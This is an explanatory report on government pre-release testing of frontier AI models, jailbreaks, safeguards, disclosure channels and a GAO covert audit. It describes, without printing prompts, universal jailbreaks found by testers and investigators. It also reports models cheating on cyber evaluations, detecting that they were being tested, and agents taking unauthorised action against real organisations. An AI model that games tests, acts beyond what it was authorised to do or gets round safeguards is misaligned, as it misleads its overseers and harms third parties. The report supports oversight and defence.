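# How governments test frontier AI models and respond to vulnerabilities reported after release

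## Models, safeguards and the bodies that test them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI in the United States. Customers use them for tasks such as programming, research and office work, but some of the same skills are useful to criminals and hostile states. A model that helps owners find and repair flaws in their software can also help intruders find those flaws. Since 2023 the British and American governments have run units that examine frontier models, often before the public can use them, which is called pre-release testing. People still find ways around a model's protections after release, and someone then has to judge how serious each discovery is and whether the model should stay available.

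### Capabilities and safeguards

A model's capabilities are what it can do without safeguards. Its safeguards are the training, filters, access limits and monitoring meant to stop it from helping to cause serious harm. A developer can change the safeguards without changing the capabilities.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names, with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists access with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cybersecurity ones still on. By Anthropic's early count, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered a safeguard that hands the request to another model, and in those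 sessions Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5.

Most of the difference between the two comes from safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs and block those they judge dangerous. When one of Fable 5's classifiers flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the request goes to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told of the switch. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 can safely take these requests because it lacks the ability to complete the high-risk ones. The classifiers also catch many harmless requests, and for those a weaker model's answer is better than a refusal.

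The classifiers catch harmless requests because much of security work is dual use, meaning that the same task serves attack and defence. In its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use covers tasks that professional security testers do every day, such as breaking into a client's network with permission. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other widely available tools already find, and benign use covers ordinary debugging and repair. High-risk dual use is hard to handle because its legitimacy depends on who is asking and under what authority, and the wording of a request rarely shows either. For Fable 5, Anthropic blocked the whole group, together with a "safety margin" of requests that are probably innocent. With Mythos 5, it vets the customer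 instead.

A model can have dangerous capabilities that its safeguards keep users from reaching, so testers measure both how dangerous the model would be without safeguards and how hard the safeguards are to get past. For the first kind of test, developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards agency. An alarming result from such a version describes the underlying model and may reveal very little about the product on sale.

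### Jailbreaks, and why no model fully resists them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It only gives access to capabilities the model already has, so the harm it can do depends on how capable the model is as well as on how much the technique unlocks. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few specific behaviours, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour with one technique. The difference matters because a real cyberattack usually takes several different steps, and a narrow jailbreak may help with only one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a prompt gets past the classifier but reaches only the safety margin, and so yields help that was unlikely to be harmful.

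Developers search for jailbreaks by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company's staff, private firms, the US government and the UK's testers spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. None found a universal jailbreak, though the UK team made progress towards one in a brief session.

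The UK government acknowledged in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the safeguards of the time could not stop determined people from misusing AI systems. Two years later, every system the institute had tested was still vulnerable to some form of jailbreak, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025). The release also reports that the time the institute's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement.

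When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. Developers have an interest in that view because it makes each new jailbreak look like an ordinary event rather than a defect. But Anthropic took this position three days before the government restricted Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, and the British results, which come from a body with no product to sell, also support it. Together, the two sources establish that no developer had done this, but not that it is impossible.

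Jailbreaks are also likely to remain a problem because classifiers are AI systems that sometimes miss harmful requests and block harmless ones. People can phrase a request in endless ways, and an attacker needs only one that the developer failed to anticipate. A wider safety margin catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work, and a model that refused everything would resist every attack but be useless. When Anthropic trained a new classifier against a jailbreak reported in June 2026, the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic also says that flaws in ordinary software are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

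So developers try to make jailbreaking harder. Anthropic calls its approach "defense in depth". It layers several imperfect safeguards so that a jailbreak is either narrow or takes a lot of work to produce, and it uses monitoring to catch attacks that get through. For its most capable models, the company began keeping all customer traffic for 30 days, partly so that its staff could study attacks spread over many requests. Defense in depth depends on the developer being able to see an attack and change the product afterwards, which is possible only for some models.

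### Hosted and open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The weights of a hosted model stay on computers controlled by the developer or its cloud partners. Every user request goes through those computers, so the developer can add or tighten a classifier, close an account or switch the model off. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, within hours of a US government order. It brought Fable 5 back on July 1 with a new classifier, which customers did not have to install.

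Even here, withdrawing a model takes it from defenders as well as attackers. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that parts of the US National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 during the June dispute. Withdrawal also does nothing about what users have already obtained, which may include a list of software flaws or a large store of answers with which to train a rival model. Training a model on another's answers is called distillation, and Anthropic runs a separate classifier against it on the ground that the resulting models could circulate without proper safeguards.

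Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer publishes the weights for others to download and modify. Once the weights are published, there is no central point of control. A classifier is separate from the weights, so a downloader can leave it off. Refusals trained into the model are also less secure, because anyone who can modify the weights can try to train them away. The developer can take down its download page or publish a safer version, but neither step removes or changes the copies people have already downloaded.

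Testing before release seems to matter most for open-weight models, because later findings can't change who gets the model. But in August 2026 the White House told major developers that its new voluntary testing programme would leave open-weight models out. On the same day the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told a security conference that the administration wanted American open models to be the world's preferred choice. The administration argues that such models lower costs, support academic research, and let an organisation use AI without sending sensitive data to an outside company. None of these benefits makes it possible to recall a model after release. British ministers, by contrast, promised in a statement to UK Parliament that their institute would test models from any country, "open or closed".

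### The testing bodies

Three government bodies matter most here. Two of them can only advise.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. By May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had all agreed to give it early access to their models, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had never seen. But CAISI has no permanent legal basis and can't make a company fix a weak safeguard it finds. NIST describes the result of its work as "voluntary product improvements".

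Outsiders may not hear about the weakness either. In a letter of June 30, 2026, Senator Budd raised reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

The UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, is the British government body that tests AI models. It too began in 2023, under the name AI Safety Institute. In its founding paper, the UK government wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions. The institute has since grown to more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, by its own account, but its powers have not grown. When ministers announced further AI protections in October 2026, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that they contained "no new regulatory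 power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

UK AISI also depends on foreign companies for the models it tests. It gets early access through voluntary agreements, and in September 2026 press reports claimed the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The following month the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he was cautious about how permanent such access can be when someone else owns the technology.

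The third body, the National Security Agency (NSA), does make a decision, though a limited one. The NSA is the US intelligence agency for intercepted communications and cyber operations. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, national security agencies build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and set a threshold. The NSA's director then decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model passes the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, is consulted on building the process, but the order does not list it among those the director must consult about a particular model.

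The label leads to a request for early access. The order provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", meaning outside organisations that get the model early. Developers can decline to take part but can't refuse the label, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

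Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside expert placed to catch an error. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres do the assessing while cleared agencies make the final decision. Secrecy makes the objection harder to answer, because the test is classified and developers see the assessments only "as appropriate". As of September 10, the White House had still not published the voluntary framework it completed in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

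### Testing, approval and licensing

Testing produces information. Approval, or clearance, is an authority's decision that a product may be released. Licensing goes further and makes it illegal to develop or sell the product without permission, which the authority can refuse or withdraw. A new medicine needs clearance, but a frontier model in the United States or Britain is at most tested, and its developer is generally free to release it even if the results are worrying. A good result has no legal force either. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers found Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but this was an expert opinion and did not amount to permission to release the model.

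The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the June order as stopping short of licensing or required preclearance, and points to the holes that a voluntary scheme can leave. Major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the problem. (An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and the president rejected it.)

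Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models, and section 5 preserves the authority that other laws give federal agencies. The order therefore left the government's powers to stop a model unchanged, although some press accounts described it as prohibiting a mandatory approval process. Ten days after signing it, the administration used export controls, a separate body of law, to restrict both of Anthropic's new models. On June 26, more than two weeks after Mythos 5 was released, the administration approved its return to a set of US organisations.

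## What testing before release can establish

A government test can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than it can show that a model is safe. If a model breaks into a practice network, it has that ability, and if a tester gets forbidden help from it, its safeguards can be bypassed. If an attempt fails, the model may be weak or its safeguards strong, but the testers may equally have had too little time, money or ingenuity to succeed.

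A full test runs roughly as follows, though any step can fail. The developer agrees to give the testers access and supplies versions of the model with the safeguards on and with them reduced. The testers measure what the model can do, then attack the safeguards and tell the developer what they found. The developer makes repairs, and the testers attack the safeguards again.

### Access and the June order

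American testing depends on voluntary agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI allow evaluations both before and after release, and that CAISI has renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the new agreements also allow testing in classified settings. But because the agreements are voluntary, a developer can refuse testing, hand a model over late, or supply an early version that differs from the one it will sell.

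CAISI's own position was insecure from the start. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that CAISI had to take down its announcement of the agreements soon after posting it, while the White House was still working on the June order, and that the finished order gave CAISI no role.

Section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409 gives the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build the classified tests and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. It leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, which could mean setting the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both. Liu takes it to mean both in the article for the Federation of American Scientists. The administration has cut CISA's staff by a third, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, so the agency may have trouble doing its share.

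The classified tests cover only cyber capabilities. The order does not call for testing a model's safeguards or whether it would help with biological weapons, though officials could test both with the access that developers give them.

Section 3(b) covers that access. A developer can first ask whether a model it is building meets the definition. The government can then have a covered model for up to 30 days, with no minimum. This period ends when the first trusted partners get the model, which is earlier than the public release date that press accounts often give. The section grants no licensing power, and under section 5(c) the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If officials kept a model for 40 days, or let its details leak, the developer could not sue under the order, though it might have a claim under a contract or another law.

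Section 2(d) of the order sets up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse under the Treasury, where agencies, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators are to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which to patch first. The text does not mention jailbreaks, so the order gives someone who finds a weakness in a model's own safeguards no obvious place to report it.

Officials finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline, according to Semafor, but most of what outsiders know about it comes from leaks. Axios's *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on White House meetings, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The models are to stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who uses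 them. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the public version, which would reduce the risk of testing a model that differs from the one released.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) first reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, and the White House does not appear to have published it since. Companies are using it anyway. In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its new Astra model for review and found the process "productive". Outsiders know this only because Altman mentioned it. CBS News notes that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or even say who took part.

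De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, objects that the government has handled similar secrets better. Export rules for encryption have long stated publicly how strong a product must be to fall under control, while the assessment methods stayed classified. Semafor's *View* is less concerned about the secrecy, arguing that there is little to hide because nobody can yet certify a model as safe and the reviews mainly give the US government a head start on what is coming. That may be true, but developers still need to know when to submit a model, and the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that under a classified threshold they may not know this in advance. The better reply to De Mooy is that hacking ability is much harder to express as a published number than the length of an encryption key, because it depends heavily on how one measures it.

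### Measuring what a model can do

Capability tests usually require a version of the model with reduced safeguards. UK AISI measures hacking ability with capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to exploit a flaw to retrieve hidden text. A cyber range is a simulated network where the model has to chain many such steps together.

In the spring of 2026, UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports an average success rate of 71.4% on the hardest capture-the-flag tasks, against 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company, in 2 of 10 attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

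Eight failures in ten may understate what the model can do, because testers have to cap the number of tokens, the small chunks of text in which a model reads and writes, that it may use on each attempt. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.5, the technical report that accompanies a release, that performance on the ranges was still improving when the model reached UK AISI's cap of 100 million tokens. A state or a well-funded criminal group can pay for more. UK AISI has since found that raising the cap changes which tasks models can solve and how fast frontier models seem to be improving.

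Some testing errors make a model look more capable than it is. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut gets credit for a skill it may not have, so testers need to read the record of what it did as well as the score. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, says in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake made while booking it.

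Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Apollo Research, a private firm, tested a late version of GPT-5.5 for deception. In 22.1% of samples, the model's output included a clear suspicion that it was being tested, up from 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4. Apollo saw no deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, on tasks designed to provoke it. But on one of those tasks, the model showed awareness of the test in about half of the samples, and Apollo could not say how it would have behaved without that awareness.

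Testing can also do harm. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents at UK AISI took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute has since changed the security of its testing environment, and it ran its next major exercise without internet access.

That exercise was Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range. When UK AISI published the results on December 1, 2026, two of the models it had tested, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, already had public versions. Institute staff had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The staff had not planted a route for an attacker to find. The models started on a machine with network access but no login credentials, and had to obtain the scrambled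 password of the administrator who controls the fictional company's research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models ran experiments, combined what they learned across systems and built their own tools.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it was able to finish, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's result is strong evidence of a high success rate, because a model with a true rate below about 78% would succeed in all 12 runs less than one time in twenty.

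However, these results are evidence about this range under these conditions. Automated protection was running, but no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and one of Windows' standard password defences was off for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. UK AISI acknowledges that this amounted to starting from "a position of assumed compromise", Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The institute calls the results a minimum because a larger budget or human help might improve them, but a real intruder starting outside the network would have faced a harder task. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also cautioned, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the results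 don't show a model evading a capable security team.

UK AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the December results are good evidence of what the two models can do but don't show how hard it would be for a customer to get the same help from the public versions.

### Attacking the safeguards, repairing them and testing again

Testing the model alone can give a misleading picture of the product the public will get, so testers need that product with every filter in place. When OpenAI had experts test GPT-5.5 for biological misuse, sustained jailbreaking made the model itself fail, but a separate classifier caught the high-priority cases.

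When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. The jailbreak produced forbidden help on every malicious request OpenAI had provided, including in long sessions where the model acts over many turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify the final fix because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

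OpenAI launched the model without that confirmation, though it had other evidence. The final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from outside red-teamers' own campaigns. But blocking known jailbreaks is the least that a repair should do. The failed retest left open the more important question of whether a skilled team could find a new one in another six hours.

Testers can also misjudge what they find. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and found two security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent in an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let an intruder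 control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI had early access to the product but did this red-teaming after its release. Testers who had to finish by the release date might have stopped at the first judgment and recorded the flaws as harmless.

### Who learns the results

CAISI used to publish some of its evaluations. On June 9, 2026, a week after the president signed the order, Amrith Ramkumar reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that the White House was restricting CAISI. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's account, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, unnamed sources said that officials, including National Cyber Director Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect, but expected it to keep testing internally. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter*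 (2026) draws on the Journal's report. Budd supported the NSA's new role but objected to the pause because outside researchers build on CAISI's published findings and businesses had used them to avoid insecure Chinese models.

Despite the pause, in July the two governments' testers released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a new Chinese model. But by November the Associated Press was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration had by then renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. CAISI's $10 million annual budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

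The companies will arrange further testing themselves. At a White House meeting on December 3, six agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month under a separate accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Keeping an unrepaired jailbreak secret is reasonable, since attackers could use it if it were published. It is much harder to justify secrecy about how long a test lasted, which version the testers had and whether they got to check the repair. Without these details, outsiders can't judge how much it means when a test finds no vulnerabilities. The public knows them for GPT-5.5 because OpenAI put them in its system card.

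### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a model has a jailbreak that people find, on average, once in every 5,000 hours of probing (an invented figure). If each hour has the same small chance of success, regardless of earlier hours, the probability of finding nothing in t hours is e^(−t/5,000).

A jailbreak found soon after release is weak evidence that the testers did a bad job. Suppose a model has a jailbreak that takes an average of 5,000 hours of attempts to find. Testers who spend 3,000 hours on the model will miss it with probability e^(−0.6), or about 55%. If users together spend 10,000 hours a day trying to get past the safeguards after release, they will find it on the first day with probability 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%. The probability that testers miss the jailbreak and users then find it within a day is therefore about 47% (0.55 × 0.86).

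In practice, testers don't know the true hourly rate of success, r, and have to estimate it from a test with no successes. The probability of n hours without a success is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn equals ln 20, or about 3. So if the true rate were above 3/n, a test of n hours would produce no successes less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. The confidence level describes how often the method would be wrong, rather than the probability that the rate is this low, which would also depend on what one believed before the test.

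If testers spend 3,000 hours without finding a jailbreak, the bound is one jailbreak per 1,000 hours. Several teams together spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5 before its launch, so 3,000 hours is not unrealistically low. At one jailbreak per 1,000 hours, users who together probe for 10,000 hours a day would make about ten discoveries on the first day. Even 30,000 clean hours would not rule out a flaw that users had a 63% chance of finding on the first day. To bring that chance below 5%, testers would need about 584,000 clean hours, or nearly 300 people working full time for a year.

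The calculation assumes that all hours are alike, which probably underestimates the testers. An expert should find more in an hour than a curious customer would, so 3,000 expert hours may be equivalent to many more hours of ordinary probing.

Most of the other assumptions have the opposite effect and make the 3/n bound too low. Hours of testing are rarely independent, because members of one team share methods and run into the same dead ends. As a result, 3,000 hours from one team may provide no more information than a few hundred from people with different ideas.

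The rate isn't constant either. An attacker learns from failed attempts, so the chance of success can rise as the work goes on, and a short test that finds nothing is weak evidence about a long campaign. The rate also differs between models, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's figures for successive generations show, so evaluators can't assume that an estimate for one model holds for the next. New techniques can also raise the rate suddenly. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and a method like that can make earlier estimates based on human effort obsolete.

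The bound applies only to what the testers were looking for and to the version they tested. Even if they find no universal jailbreaks, there could be any number of narrow ones. If a developer changes a classifier after a discovery, the hours spent testing the old version count for less, because the change may have fixed one vulnerability and introduced another. The new version may well be safer, but there is less evidence of that until someone tests it again. UK AISI had no usable hours of testing on the final version of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards.

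## How a vulnerability report is received, checked and graded

After a model is released, many more people probe its safeguards than tested them beforehand, and some of them find jailbreaks. They have to decide whom to tell. Whoever receives the report has to reproduce the jailbreak, work out what it lets an attacker do and decide how urgently to act. Software companies have had routines for handling vulnerability reports for decades, but AI developers can copy only some of them.

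### Where a report can go

Most companies that sell AI products make no provision for jailbreak reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 such companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific risks. Most policies that dealt with AI flaws accepted reports of model extraction (copying a model by querying it), but only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks. Among companies that build their own models, only 8% had no reporting channel.

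Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety research programme, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. By their account, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Google points users to feedback buttons inside its products, which have no room for describing a method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

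OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes that pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, they need the company's consent to discuss jailbreaks, even those it has already fixed. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* leaves rewards to the company's discretion, under an internal rubric. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic opened a different channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing an agreement, tell other developers about the jailbreak, and publish once they have settled the timing with Anthropic.

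Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic opened the cyber channel after the government had restricted Fable 5. There is also a safety reason to treat the two fields differently. A software owner can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model has revealed, but there is no such fix for instructions for a chemical weapon. That justifies keeping prompts and outputs secret, but not hiding that a jailbreak existed or how long the developer took to fix it.

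Some finders report vulnerabilities by other routes. A business partner can call someone it knows at the developer, and its findings can also reach the government, as Amazon's did in the Fable 5 case. Government testers report directly to the developer, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent, and outsiders learn of the report only if the testers or the developer publish it. Anyone can post a jailbreak online, which puts pressure on the developer but also gives attackers the technique. After Anthropic disputed one such public claim about Fable 5, Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* observed that these disputes usually offer little evidence that others can reproduce, so the side with more credibility tends to win.

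### Coordinated disclosure and the missing patch

In software, the usual compromise between secrecy and publication is coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, then allows a limited time for repairs, often a few months, before publishing. The delay protects users, and the prospect of publication gives the vendor a reason to hurry. If the flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator can notify all of them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988.

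Anthropic follows the same practice when its models find flaws in other people's software. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy, it may publish details sooner if they are already public or would help defend against an attack in progress, and later if the patch is unusually hard to install. Anthropic also supports researchers' right to publish flaws in its conventional software. Its weapons-related jailbreak programme is much more restrictive than either policy.

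Setting a repair period assumes that the flaw can be repaired. A software patch usually changes specific lines of code, and users can then check the version number to see whether they have the fix. Jailbreaks instead exploit what a model has learned. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that flaws in these models are harder to identify precisely because the models are shaped by data rather than a programmer's logic. The developer usually trains a classifier to recognise the reported technique, which stops most attempts but not all. If it stops 99% of them, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of at least one success, unless the developer notices and closes the account.

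Blocking one jailbreak technique leaves others available. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the cybersecurity newsletter Resilient Cyber. A developer can still block a particular technique, but there is some disagreement about how hard that is. Google keeps jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme because, it argues, fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

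Developers can update a hosted model centrally, so a repair period of days may be enough, whereas software needs months. They cannot repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, however long the repair period is.

Jailbreaks also carry over from one company's products to another's more easily than most bugs do. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, describes universal jailbreaks as a coordination problem rather than a bug in one vendor's product. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone who finds a vulnerability affecting several AI services to report it to each company separately.

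### Proposals for a shared channel

British officials were early supporters of adapting software vulnerability disclosure to AI. In 2025 the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre published *From bugs to bypasses*, which examined how disclosure could work for AI safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two bodies considered OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes a useful strategy. Professional Security reports that they also suggested principles for running such programmes, based partly on the institute's experience judging a public red-teaming contest.

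The most developed proposal since then is the reporting tool in *FLARE-AI* (2026), for which Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, how the finder accessed it and where the finder was, but of these details most forms cover only the model's name. Recipients also want to know whether the finder has disclosed the vulnerability publicly or is about to, since that changes how urgent the report is, but only two forms include this question.

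A finder using FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Other reports require only six fields, but finders can fill in up to 30 to give more detail. The finder then chooses which developers, coordinators and databases should receive the report, and the tool sends all of them the same machine-readable file.

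FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched on July 1, 2026, and delivered reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). One of them is CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, its experts will review the reports, arrange disclosure with the affected companies and, where appropriate, issue the CVE numbers that identify flaws in ordinary software. FLARE-AI's developers have yet to measure whether it leads to faster repairs. Sending reports to more organisations also increases the risk that a jailbreak will leak before it is repaired.

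Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would also judge the reports. It would grade each jailbreak against a common rubric, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and publish figures on how often jailbreaks occur and how long fixes take. It could not force a developer to fix anything, but its figures would show which developers were slow to do so.

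### The GAO's covert audit

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and investigations for Congress, examined jailbreaks after Senator Maggie Hassan asked it to describe how people could misuse commercial AI. In spring 2026, its investigators tested four products without telling the developers.

In GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), investigators consulted experts and chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. They tested the four most-used platforms as of April 2026 (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini), randomly assigning two to each scenario. All four platforms resisted to some degree, for example by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. Investigators used common techniques to get past this resistance, and in less than 12 hours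 per platform they had information for an attack, including a method and specific targets. Three platforms also suggested when to attack.

The GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* mentions mistakes in the plans, such as inaccurate maps and an attack date that did not match the intended event. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together. OpenAI asked the GAO to clarify which details came from which source.

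The audit is good evidence that people could jailbreak all four products with known techniques. It is weak evidence of how often they would succeed, and no evidence of which product is safest. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that the GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to compare platforms. The report does not identify which platform produced which plan, and it omits the prompts for safety reasons.

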